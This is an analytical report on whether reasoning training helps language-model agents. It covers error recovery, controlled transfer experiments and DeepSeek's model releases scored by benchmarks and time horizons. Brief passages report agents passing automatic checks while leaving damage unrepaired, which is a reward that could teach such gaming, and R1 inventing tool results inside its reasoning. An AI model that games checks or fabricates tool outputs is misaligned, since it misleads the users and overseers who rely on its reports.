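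The error formula can be applied to real agents using the error counts from three models that attempted the desktop tasks. One model made 1.9 errors per attempt and repaired 46% of them. The other two made 1.0 and 0.8 errors per attempt and repaired 66% and 61%, respectively. These two left about a third as many errors unrepaired per attempt as the first, more because they made fewer errors than because they repaired a larger share. These figures depend on which errors the annotators could see, and the three models differ in much more than their reinforcement learning.

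In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) found much less recovery. They collected 129 situations in which an agent had just made a real mistake, restored each situation exactly and asked 12 models to continue from there. The best model fully recovered only 16% of the time. Full recovery meant repairing the error without damaging anything else, finishing the task and, in some settings, telling the user what had happened.

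The selection of errors explains much of the gap. Every situation in *SecondChance* contains an error that the agent hasn't yet repaired, so easy slips that agents correct at once are less likely to appear. Many of the errors also give no visible sign. A mistyped city is visible on the screen, but if an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, the tool returns a success message. The agent notices the mistake only if it compares what it did with what the user asked for, or looks up the line's new settings.

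Models can struggle to fix a mistake even after they know about it. In one of the three sets of tasks, telling models that an earlier action was wrong, or even which action it was, made almost no difference. When Dokme and colleagues also explained what the action had changed and how to undo it, the models corrected 70 of 228 errors that had a known fix, compared with 10 without help, but they fully recovered in only 37 cases. In *When Tools Fail* (2026), which tests agents with faulty tools, a hint similarly raised the success rates of four open-weight models by only one to six percentage points.

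Some mistakes can't be repaired. Dokme and colleagues proved this for 15 of the 129 situations by examining the environment's code. Where they could identify exactly when repair became impossible, it was at the mistaken action itself. Backtracking can't help in these cases, so the model has to check before it acts. The benefit of that caution shows up in p, not in r.

Agentic training may not reliably teach models to repair their errors either, because what they learn depends on what the reward measures. In one set of tasks, 40 of 84 successful attempts left the original error in place. Some passed the task's automatic checks with a duplicate payment still on the account. If developers used those checks as the reward, they would reinforce completing the task without repairing the damage. They can design better rewards that also test for damage, for example by giving no credit for a software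 fix that breaks something else.

### How much of the skill carries over

Judging whether a step is good seems to help with both reasoning and acting. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed a model situations from household, shopping and science tasks, each with an expert's action and a different action that an untrained model had proposed. The model had to reason about which was better and earned a reward for choosing the expert's. It never carried out either action during this stage, so the training resembles reasoning training on problems taken from an agent's work.

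On the household tasks, the comparison stage alone raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 50% to 62%. Imitating expert actions alone raised it to 86%, and doing the comparison stage first raised it to 90%. Practice in judging actions therefore helped but didn't replace practice in producing them. The model trained only on household comparisons also scored better than the original on mathematics and science questions, which suggests that the two kinds of task require some of the same judgement.

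Repairing a wrong action is a different skill from choosing the right one, however. For comparison, Liu and colleagues tested Agent-R, an earlier method that trains models to imitate trajectories in which an agent makes a mistake and then corrects it. Compared with ordinary imitation, Agent-R slightly raised Qwen3-8B's score on household tasks but lowered its average scores on shopping and science tasks. Training on examples of recovery evidently doesn't guarantee that a model learns when and how to recover.

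The evidence that reasoning training teaches recovery in an environment is much weaker. Reasoning training can strengthen backtracking in text, and thinking can stop old mistakes from causing new ones. Either might make an agent less likely to repeat a failed command, but the comparison of GPT-4 and o1 can't separate that effect from the effect of the new harness. Better reasoning should also help an agent work out what caused an error message. But solving mathematics problems gives a model no practice at checking whether a command that appeared to succeed changed the right record, or at undoing a wrong change.

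## Controlled tests of transfer between reasoning problems and agent tasks

Reasoning training might still make a model a better agent without practice on agent tasks. Researchers can test this by training a model on reasoning problems and measuring it on agent tasks, or the reverse. Improvement on the kind of task the model wasn't trained on is called transfer. Unlike comparisons between commercial releases, these experiments can hold the starting model, the harness and the thinking time fixed.

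### The ideal experiment

The ideal experiment would start with four copies of a model that has only been pretrained. One copy would get reasoning training, one agentic training, one both, and one neither. Their time horizons would fill in the four cells of the invented table. The two copies given only one kind of training would get equal amounts of computation.

All four copies would first imitate a few transcripts that show how to call a tool. Otherwise the copy trained on mathematics might fail agent tasks only because it writes commands in the wrong format. Each copy would then attempt the same reasoning problems and agent tasks, with the same harness and token budget. The researchers would repeat the procedure several times, because two training runs with the same recipe can end with different scores.

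Transfer from reasoning to agent tasks would then be the gain on agent tasks from reasoning training divided by the gain from agentic training. If reasoning training raised the score on agent tasks by 4 points and agentic training raised it by 10, transfer would be 40%. The same calculation works in the other direction.

Equal computation is hard to define. One attempt at an agent task can take 100,000 tokens and spend much of its time waiting for programs to run, so matching the number of attempts, the number of tokens or the hours of computer time would give three different experiments. Several of the published experiments also start with a model that its developer has already trained to reason, so they measure the effect of a little more training rather than the effect of training a model to reason for the first time.

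### Games, mathematics and code from one starting model

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) came closest to this design. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model with four billion parameters: one on 100 games, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 short programming problems. All three had the same learning rate and number of attempts per update. In the games, the model receives a grid of symbols for things like trees, water and lava, chooses a move and then receives the new grid. This is a simple form of agentic training, with many actions and visible results but no files or programs.

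The researchers then gave all the models 3,100 puzzles from Reasoning Gym, which covers topics such as algebra, geometry and graphs. They also tested the game-trained copy on competition mathematics and software repair.

| Training | Reasoning Gym | Competition mathematics | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (576 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.0% | 78.6% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Games | 63.5% | 78.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
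| Mathematics | 62.3% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Code | 59.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Training on games raised the puzzle score by 7.4 points (95% interval 6.6 to 8.3), slightly more than training on mathematics did. This gain may come mostly from the model learning to finish within the token limit, rather than from strong transfer from agentic training to reasoning. The share of its answers that hit the limit of about 32,800 tokens fell from 22.6% to 6.5%, and the average answer became a third shorter. If the model got a little under half of the extra finished answers right and otherwise stayed the same, that would explain the whole gain. On competition mathematics, where the limit was twice as high, the score didn't change.

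The advantage of training on games over training on mathematics is also uncertain. Games led by 1.2 points at the highest token limit, but mathematics led at the two lowest limits, and the results were too close to separate at the limit in between. The comparison may also have been unfair to mathematics, because the games kept generating new situations while the copy trained on mathematics saw the same 100 questions repeatedly. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained each copy only once, so their intervals cover the noise in testing but not the variation between training runs.

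Training on games didn't measurably improve software repair. Scores changed by −4.8 to 0.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and by −1.6 to +3.3 points on SWE-bench Pro, all within the noise. The model had clearly learned the games, since its average score on new instances rose from 0.01 to 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. But it solves fewer than a tenth of the repair tasks, so it may be too weak for better habits to show in its repair scores.

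The table has no results for the mathematics and code copies on the repair tasks. Running these existing copies on those tasks would have tested transfer from reasoning to agent tasks with almost everything else held fixed.

### From mathematics to tool use

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, studied what a model gains from training on mathematics alone. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model with no training as an assistant, on 47,000 mathematics problems. For one copy, they used reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct final answer. They trained the other to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, including the long chains of thought.

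| Test | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Short programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Questions about plans (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

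The model trained with reinforcement learning improved on all twelve benchmarks. The copy trained to imitate solutions improved nearly as much at mathematics, but got worse at programming and lost 27 points on following instructions. An agent has to follow instructions from its user and its harness, so imitating long mathematical solutions could plausibly make a model worse at agent tasks even as it improves at mathematics. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern among models that other groups had released. On tasks outside reasoning, average scores fell for all nine models trained by imitation and rose for five of the six trained by reinforcement learning.

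However, the experiment doesn't include an agent task. The closest test is ACPBench, which the paper counts as agent planning, but it consists of multiple-choice questions about actions in simple worlds, and the model never takes them. Both copies gained more than 50 points on it, and the one trained by imitation gained slightly more. The starting score of 10.7% is below what guessing among four or five options would earn, so the untrained model probably often failed to answer in the required form, and either kind of training could have fixed that.

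ACPBench also dominates the paper's measure of transfer, which divides the average relative gain on other benchmarks by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the copy trained with reinforcement learning, transfer to other kinds of reasoning is about 80%, but it would be about 15% without ACPBench. Smaller differences in the table deserve little weight because each copy had only one training run. The 1.8-point lead of reinforcement learning over imitation in science amounts to three or four of the 198 questions.

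In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested tool use after mathematics training. They first trained the same starting model to imitate about 220,000 examples of function calls, instruction following and chat, with no long reasoning. They then applied reinforcement learning on 42,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. During an attempt, the model could write Python code, run it and read the output, for up to 10 turns at first and 15 later.

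Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 3.3% to 80.6%, and its GPQA-Diamond score rose from 42.1% to 60.9%. On BFCL v3, which tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments, its score fell from 63.1% to 60.8%. The researchers ran that test only once, so the drop may be noise. In their abstract, they still credit the model with strong generalisation to tool use because it beat the much larger DeepSeek-V3 (57.6%). But its score was already higher than DeepSeek-V3's before reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge in their discussion that tool use didn't improve.

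The Python tool makes this a mixed case. The problems and rewards are those of reasoning training, but the model also acts, reads the results and repairs its code, as in agentic training. If its tool use had improved, it would have been impossible to tell whether better reasoning or practice with Python was responsible. Python is also a very undemanding environment. The model uses it for calculations and doesn't need to discover hidden facts about a project, and a failed program does no lasting damage.

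Tool use didn't improve even though the training included a tool, which is modest evidence against transfer from mathematics to agent tasks. The evidence is only modest because the earlier imitation training had already taught function calling directly, which left less to gain, and because BFCL doesn't measure long projects.

The training records suggest one reason why the practice didn't transfer further. With an ordinary reward for correct answers, the share of faulty tool calls in successful attempts fell at first, then stayed at about 10%. An attempt with several broken programs earned as much as a clean one, so the reward did not discourage these errors. Shang and colleagues reduced them further by choosing mostly clean successes for the model to learn from. Without a step like this, rewards for correct mathematics answers teach tool use only as far as the answer depends on it.

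### From household tasks to mathematics

Liu and colleagues, whose training method rewards a model for choosing the better of two actions, also measured how training on agent tasks affects reasoning. They trained Qwen3-8B, which could already reason at length, on about 10,000 situations from simulated household tasks. They then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on GPQA-Diamond. The margins in the table are standard deviations over three rounds of testing, not over separate training runs.

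| Training on household tasks | Household success | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.0% | 86.9% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 1.9 |
| Imitation of expert actions | 85.7% | 87.0% ± 0.3 | 44.6% ± 1.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 87.1% ± 0.8 | 52.4% ± 1.3 |
| Choosing between actions | 62.1% | 87.7% ± 0.2 | 53.4% ± 0.6 |

Training the model to choose between actions gave the best reasoning scores, but the gains were four questions in mathematics and fewer than four in science, about as large as the spread between rounds of testing. A further experiment makes broad transfer less likely. On 400 new pairs of household actions, this training raised the model's accuracy from 45% to 86.5%, and the trained model still got 80.8% right when it had to choose without writing any reasoning. It had apparently learned mostly to recognise good household actions at once,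 which does not help with physics problems.

Ordinary agentic training, in the third row, is the more relevant case here. It nearly doubled success on household tasks and left both reasoning scores unchanged. Imitation alone lowered the science score by seven points, and the reinforcement learning that followed reversed the drop. Both from reasoning to agent tasks and from agent tasks to reasoning, imitation lowered performance outside the subject it trained on, while reinforcement learning avoided or reversed such losses.

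Liu and colleagues also ran a rare comparison with equal amounts of training. One run gave the model in the third row another round of reinforcement learning. The other added a round of choosing between actions before all the rest of that model's training. The extra reinforcement learning lowered household success to 90.0%, while the choosing stage raised it to 96.2%. The gap was wider on simulated science experiments, where the average score out of 100 was 20.1 with the extra reinforcement learning and 34.6 with the choosing stage. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a test of the two kinds of training in combination, but the choosing problems came from the agent's own tasks, and mathematics problems might not have the same effect.

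### From office work to software

The clearest transfer so far is from one kind of agent work to another. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of which are active at a time. The 363 training tasks covered documents, spreadsheets, web research and calendars, but no software engineering. A program checked the final state of the files and services against several criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

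| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New office tasks (40 tasks) | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4 (function calling) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (731 tasks) | 20.5% | 26.3% |

On SWE-bench Pro the model solved about 42 more tasks than before, a gain of 5.8 points. If the two test runs are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 1.5 to 10 points. Random variation in testing is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but variation in training is harder to rule out because there was only one training run.

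The trained model also ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts at software tasks, compared with 38% for the original model, and its changes added an average of 112 lines of code instead of 416. One task required replacing some old functions with new ones. The original model confirmed that the new functions were in place and stopped, although other files still called the old ones. The trained model searched for those calls and updated them. Office work could well teach this habit, since changing one spreadsheet often affects another.

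Reinforcement learning may not have caused the gain, though. The original model completed so little of the office tasks that it would seldom have passed one, so Ritchie and colleagues first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful trajectories by Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They report no scores from after this stage and before reinforcement learning. The imitation training could account for some or all of the gain, even though the trajectories contained only office work. The researchers also work for Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, and so have a commercial interest in the result.

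This experiment also had no copy trained on mathematics, so it can't show that agentic training was necessary. Training on office work helped with software repair, while training on GlyphBench's games didn't. This may be because office work has more in common with software repair, such as finding the relevant files and checking the result. But the office model was also about thirty times larger, which could explain the difference just as well.

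### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

How far training transfers depends partly on what reinforcement learning does to a model. Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that on reasoning problems it mostly makes existing abilities more likely to appear. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) summarises their claim: much of the gain in pass@1, the share of problems solved at the first attempt, comes from concentrating probability on solutions the original model could already produce.

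Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. In 200 attempts, it has a 98% chance of solving the problem at least once. If training raises the success rate to 80%, a benchmark that allows one attempt will show a large improvement, even though the model could already solve the problem before training.

Evidence from Huan and colleagues fits this view. They took answers from their trained models and checked how highly the original model would have ranked each token. In an answer to one mathematics problem, only 15 tokens had changed rank after reinforcement learning, compared with 390 after imitation, so the model trained by reinforcement learning was writing almost what the original would have written. The few changes may still matter a great deal, since they included linking words such as "But" and "So", which can change the direction of an argument. The earlier experiment with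 the Countdown number game also fits this view, because the model that rarely backtracked gained little from reinforcement learning until it had imitated some examples.

The choice of measure can also change which training looks better. In GlyphBench, the game-trained copy solved more puzzles per attempt than the mathematics-trained copy. With three attempts per puzzle, the mathematics-trained copy solved slightly more (74.7% against 74.2%), but the difference is small enough to be noise. Three attempts are far too few to find the limits of what either model can do.

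Epoch AI argues the opposite in its objection to Ord, saying that reinforcement learning put some of METR's tasks within reach for the first time. Abilities can also build on each other during training. If a solution needs two unusual ideas and the model tries each 1% of the time, it will combine them about once in 10,000 attempts, so rarely that in practice nobody would see it. Training on easier problems that need only one of the ideas could raise each to 50%, and the model would then combine them in a quarter of attempts.

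For long tasks, the distinction between gaining new abilities and using existing ones more reliably nearly disappears. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 100 steps without an error about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. The second model can complete much longer tasks, even though the first could already do each step. A user could not get the same result by running the first model 38,000 times, because real actions can have permanent effects and someone would have to recognise the successful attempt.

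The dispute matters for transfer, but whichever side is right, reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model does in attempts that earn a reward. Mehta and colleagues, who trained a strong coding model on agent tasks, calculate that if a model passes a task 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight usually get the same result, in which case the model learns nothing from a simple pass or fail. Mathematics training has a more basic limitation because it never rewards opening a file or running a project's tests, so it has no direct way to make those actions more common. Training on office tasks does reward checking files. Transfer should therefore be weak from mathematics to agent tasks and stronger between kinds of agent work, which is roughly what these few experiments found.

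If models already have most of the abilities, a little agentic training might also be enough to draw them out. The 363 office tasks and 3,000 transcripts are a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining, yet training on them improved work in a field they didn't cover.

### From small models to frontier models

The models in these experiments have between 4 and 122 billion parameters, and their extra training was brief. Shang and colleagues trained on 64 processors for a week, and the copy of the model that GlyphBench trained on games received 100 updates. Frontier developers train larger models for much longer, on many more kinds of problem.

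Narrow training seems to harm larger models less. Huan and colleagues compared two sizes of S1.1, a model trained to reason by imitation. On non-reasoning tasks, the 7-billion-parameter version had a transfer score of −166%, and the 32-billion-parameter version had −37%. In a second pair of models, the score improved less with size, from −35% to −25%. The damage from imitation in small models therefore probably doesn't reliably predict what would happen in frontier models.

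Positive transfer from reinforcement learning shows no such trend. In another model family, models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters had transfer scores of 94%, 10% and 60% for other kinds of reasoning. These scores are too irregular to extrapolate to a model many times larger.

Experiments on small models could also miss transfer that would appear in a large one. A habit of running tests helps little unless the model can understand why a test failed and write a better fix, so a stronger model might solve many more tasks with the same habit. Frontier models get large amounts of both kinds of training, so the effect of the combination matters most for them, but none of these experiments combined mathematics training with agentic training in the same model. The closest substitutes are reports on large open-weight models, whose developers sometimes describe the order in which they added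 each kind of training and what changed.

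## DeepSeek's models: reasoning first, agent environments later

The Chinese company DeepSeek added large-scale reasoning training in January 2025 and large-scale agentic training later that year. Its technical reports describe both, so its releases amount to a natural experiment on models much larger than those in the transfer studies. The starting point, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active at a time.

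### What R1 gained over V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, its first large reasoning model, less than a month later. Both come from the same pretrained model, V3-Base. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, using problems in mathematics, competitive programming and logic (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The training ran for 10,400 updates, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts. R1 went through several rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning, which also aimed to make it readable and helpful.

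The scores for V3 come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |

R1 scored twice as high as V3 in mathematics but only seven points higher in software repair. Its odds of success were about six times V3's in mathematics and a third higher in software repair. R1-Zero, the purest case of reasoning training, beat V3 by only one point in software repair, although it also followed instructions badly, which may have made it fail some tasks. One round of reasoning training within R1's recipe had a somewhat larger effect, raising the software repair score from 39.6% to 44.6% and the AIME mathematics score from 59.0% to 74.0%.

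This isn't a contrast between mathematics and code. R1 also beat V3 by 30 points on LiveCodeBench's short programming problems.

Guo and colleagues attribute R1's weakness on software tasks to limited reinforcement learning. DeepSeek hadn't used it extensively on these tasks because they take a long time to score, which slows training. The researchers also say that R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines and calculators, but they expected to fix this in the next version because suitable environments are "not hard to build". They present R1's weakness as a gap in its training rather than a limit of reasoning models, but they didn't test this with an ablation.

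The repair scores also come from a lenient test of agency. *SWE-RL* (2025), a paper on training models to repair software, lists both V3 and R1 with the Agentless harness. Agentless takes a model through fixed stages, such as finding the relevant code and writing a fix, so the model never has to decide what to do next.

### METR's time horizons for V3 and R1

METR's tasks do require such decisions. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) estimated V3's time horizon at about 30 minutes. A month later, using a slightly different set of tasks, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) estimated R1's time horizon at 35 minutes and V3's at just under 33. METR was surprised that so much extra thinking had made so little difference.

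In June 2025 METR tested both models again, along with an update of each, using one task suite and nearly the same harness.

| Model | Long chain of thought | 50% horizon (interval) | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V3 | no | 18 minutes (9–35) | 3.9 minutes |
| V3-0324 (March 2025) | no | 23 minutes (11–42) | 5.3 minutes |
| R1 | yes | 27 minutes (14–51) | 4.3 minutes |
| R1-0528 (May 2025) | yes | 31 minutes (13–64) | 3.8 minutes |

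This time R1's horizon was 46% longer than V3's, or a little over half a doubling. V3-0324 closed more than half of that gap without a long chain of thought, and its horizon at the 80% success rate was longer than those of both reasoning models. Under the rough conversion used earlier for thinking levels, with β at 0.6, R1's seven-point gain in software repair corresponds to a horizon about 40% longer. The close match may be luck because the intervals are so wide, but both tests suggest a small effect.

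The same data show a much larger jump at OpenAI, from 9 minutes for GPT-4o to 22 for o1-preview. METR used a different harness for each of those models, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed what else it changed. But V3 may also be a poor baseline. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, V3 was trained before its release to imitate reasoning examples from internal versions of R1. If this gave V3 part of the benefit of reasoning training, comparing it with R1 understates how much that training helps an agent.

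Some of R1's failures had little to do with reasoning. R1 had no built-in support for calling functions, and it sometimes called a tool within its chain of thought and made up the result. It also sometimes returned several commands when the harness required one. METR thought basic training as an agent might improve R1 considerably. A modest amount might be enough to fix errors like these.

R1 was also bad at recovering from mistakes. It repeatedly failed to debug its own code, and METR suspected that it would have done better by starting over. Yet reasoning training had led R1-Zero to often stop in the middle of a solution, write "wait" and reconsider. This is direct evidence that a model that learns to backtrack in text doesn't automatically learn to recover from mistakes in an environment. But the harness may have made recovery harder for R1 by removing its earlier reasoning from the record.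 METR did this because it improved R1's results on the practice tasks.

### Agent environments in V3.1 and V3.2

DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, the experimental V3.2-Exp in September and V3.2 in December. The fullest account of their training is Liu, Mei and colleagues' *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp as an agent only in search and code environments. It used the same post-training strategy for the final version of V3.1, so that model's agentic training was presumably also limited to search and code.

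For V3.2, DeepSeek expanded the supply to about 85,000 agent tasks.

| Kind of task | Number | Environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 50,275 | real search tools |
| Software repair | 24,667 | real code projects |
| Problems solved by running code | 5,908 | real code notebooks |
| General tool use | 4,417 | built by an AI agent |

The software tasks came from GitHub, where developers report problems and submit fixes. An agent installed each project and ran its tests. DeepSeek kept the environment only if the developers' own fix made at least one failing test pass without breaking any others.

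For the search tasks, one agent explored an obscure topic and wrote a question, and several others tried to answer it. DeepSeek kept only the questions whose reference answer was verified as correct and that all the other agents got wrong.

The general tasks needed no existing software. For a subject such as travel planning, an agent gathered data, wrote tools to query it, and then wrote a task, a solution and a program to check answers. It made the task harder step by step, adding tools where necessary. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou in which no hotel or restaurant is repeated and the food budget depends on the price of the second night's hotel. DeepSeek discarded tasks that V3.2 failed in all 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments.

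DeepSeek combined reasoning training, agentic training and training on human preferences for V3.2 in a single stage, because training in separate stages can make a model forget earlier skills. As a result, there is no version of V3.2 from just before agentic training began. Its post-training cost, in total, more than 10% as much as its pretraining.

V3.2 scored 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, 24 points above R1. Scores rose from 71.5% to 82.4% on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and from 65.9% to 83.3% on the short programs in LiveCodeBench, though the two models' LiveCodeBench problems differed slightly. The odds of success rose by factors of 2.8 in software repair, 1.9 in science and 2.6 in short programs. Software repair gained slightly more than the reasoning tests, whereas between V3 and R1 it had gained far less. Because reasoning also improved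 a great deal, agentic training can't explain the whole improvement from R1 to V3.2.

METR added no DeepSeek model to its results page between July 2025 and May 2026. By the same rough conversion, the gain in software repair would give V3.2 a horizon of about an hour and a half, a little over three times R1's.

### The ablation on synthetic tasks

The V3.2 report also describes a more controlled test of whether practice in the artificial environments improves work with other tools. DeepSeek started from V3.2-SFT, a checkpoint that had learned by imitation but had not yet gone through the final reinforcement learning. It then applied reinforcement learning using only the synthetic general tasks, with thinking mode off, so neither longer chains of thought nor other reinforcement learning data could explain any gain.

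The trained model improved substantially on all three benchmarks DeepSeek reports. In τ²-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline, shop and telephone customers. MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe test work with outside services through a standard interface for connecting models to tools. For comparison, DeepSeek used V3.2-Exp, whose training environments were limited to search and code, and concludes that such limited training doesn't improve scores on these benchmarks.

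The comparison with V3.2-SFT is strong evidence that agentic training improves the use of unfamiliar tools, because the two models differ only in that training. But V3.2-SFT had already been trained to imitate specialist models that DeepSeek had trained as agents, so the experiment measures only the additional gain from practice.

The comparison with V3.2-Exp is less controlled, since that model is a separate release with its own fine-tuning. But V3.2-Exp had also been trained to reason, and neither that nor its training on code and search seems to have helped it with general tools. Ritchie and colleagues found that training on office work improved software repair, so skills can transfer between kinds of agent work, but DeepSeek's result suggests that transfer depends on which kinds a developer chooses. Tasks with many different tools may teach a model habits that code and search tasks don't.

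The finished V3.2 provides some evidence that reasoning adds to the gains from this practice. Turning on its thinking mode raised its software repair score only from 72.1% to 73.1%, but raised its MCP-Mark score from 26.5% to 38.0%. In thinking mode, V3.2 also often checked its work repeatedly, which made some trajectories too long for its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

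### Speciale, trained only on reasoning

DeepSeek (2025) released V3.2 alongside a variant called V3.2-Speciale and advertised the pair as "Reasoning-first models built for agents". The slogan suits V3.2 better, because DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning data, with a weaker penalty for long answers and extra training in mathematical proofs.

Speciale scored 99.2% on the February 2025 HMMT, a university-run mathematics competition, while V3.2 scored 92.5%. Its rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was 2701, compared with 2386 for V3.2, though it used 77,000 tokens per problem instead of 42,000. It also reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics and informatics without tools or internet access.

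*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports no agent scores for Speciale. *DeepSeek-V4* names Speciale in a chart covering Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but leaves it out of the tables of agent scores. A Terminal-Bench result may therefore exist, but there is no published number to compare with V3.2's 46.4%.

That number would be unusually informative because Speciale and V3.2 share an architecture and a developer, but Speciale's reinforcement learning covered only reasoning. If Speciale matched V3.2 on agent tasks, reasoning training would look sufficient at this scale. A much lower score would suggest that agentic training accounted for the difference, or that very long reasoning hinders agents.

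### V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek changed almost everything in its V4 models, which it previewed in April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash has 284 billion. Both can take in a million tokens, about eight times as many as V3.2. DeepSeek also built a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments at once to train and test agents.

DeepSeek also replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage with one that merged more than ten specialist models, in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, into a single model. This model generated its own attempts at tasks, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist instead of rewarding it for completing the task.

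The table gives V3.2's scores with thinking on and V4's at maximum thinking.

| Test | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 82.4% | 88.1% | 90.1% |
| Olympiad mathematics (IMOAnswerBench) | 78.3% | 88.4% | 89.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.1% | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.4% | 56.9% | 67.9% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 35.2% | 47.8% | 51.8% |

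V4-Pro's gains could come from a bigger and better pretrained model. That explanation fits V4-Flash less well, because its pretrained version was no clear improvement on V3.2's in mathematics and code. It scored 57.4% on a set of competition problems, compared with 60.5% for V3.2's, and did better on one of two programming tests and worse on the other. After post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on every test in the table. Better post-training probably contributed, and the longer context may have helped. But reasoning and agent scores rose together, and DeepSeek had changed the training for both, so these results don't separate the effects of the two.

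V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, evidently improved at reasoning as well as at software engineering. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, up from 54.4% for V4-Flash, and a Codeforces rating 182 points higher. Under the standard rating formula, that rise multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.9, compared with a factor of 2.4 for the odds of success on DeepSWE. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond rose only from 89.9% to 90.9%, which makes the pattern of V3 and R1 seem to have reversed, but there is little room left to improve on that benchmark.

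The pretrained model had also changed again. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) describes a new architecture with 552 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash. DeepSeek's newest model, V4.1-Flash-1017, followed in October. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) quotes the company as promising better benchmark scores, faster task completion and shorter outputs. Either reasoning training or agentic training could produce any of these improvements.

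### Which differences survive the confounds

The small gain in time horizon from V3 to R1 is the best-supported result in the series, because both models were built on the same pretrained model and tested on software repair with the same harness. V3 was trained to imitate R1's reasoning, which narrows the gap between them, but it does so in mathematics too, and R1 still doubled V3's score there. At this scale, reasoning training greatly improved performance on mathematics and short programs but added roughly half a doubling or less to the time horizon.

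The 24-point rise in software repair from R1 to V3.2 also holds up, although its cause is less clear. R1 was tested in Agentless, and V3.2 in a harness that lets the model choose its own actions. V3.2 scored between 72% and 74% in several such harnesses, so its result doesn't depend on a single favourable one. R1 had trouble calling functions and might well have done worse in these harnesses than in Agentless. Longer thinking doesn't explain the rise either, since V3.2 scored 72.1% with its thinking mode off.

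Changes to the pretrained model may also have contributed to this step. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained V3.1's pretrained model on about 946 billion more tokens, mainly to adapt it to a way of processing long texts that takes less compute. That change probably mattered little, since V3.2-Exp also had it and performed about as well as the last version of V3.1. But V3.1's pretrained model may have been better than V3-Base, on which DeepSeek built R1, and this comparison doesn't rule that out. The other possible causes are more reasoning training, agentic training and imitation of the specialists, which DeepSeek combined without separating their effects. DeepSeek's explanation for R1's weakness points to agentic training, as does the ablation, though the ablation tested general tool use and not software repair.

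Comparisons involving long searches are the least reliable. On BrowseComp, which asks agents to find obscure facts online, V3.2 scored 51.4% with its ordinary context window. The same model scored 67.6% when the harness cleared earlier tool calls each time the window was nearly full. That 16-point gain required no additional training and is about as large as the further rise to V4-Pro's 83.4%. In DeepSeek's tests, V4's agents also had up to 512,000 tokens of context, compared with 128,000 for V3.2, so some of their improvement on other long tasks may come from the larger context.

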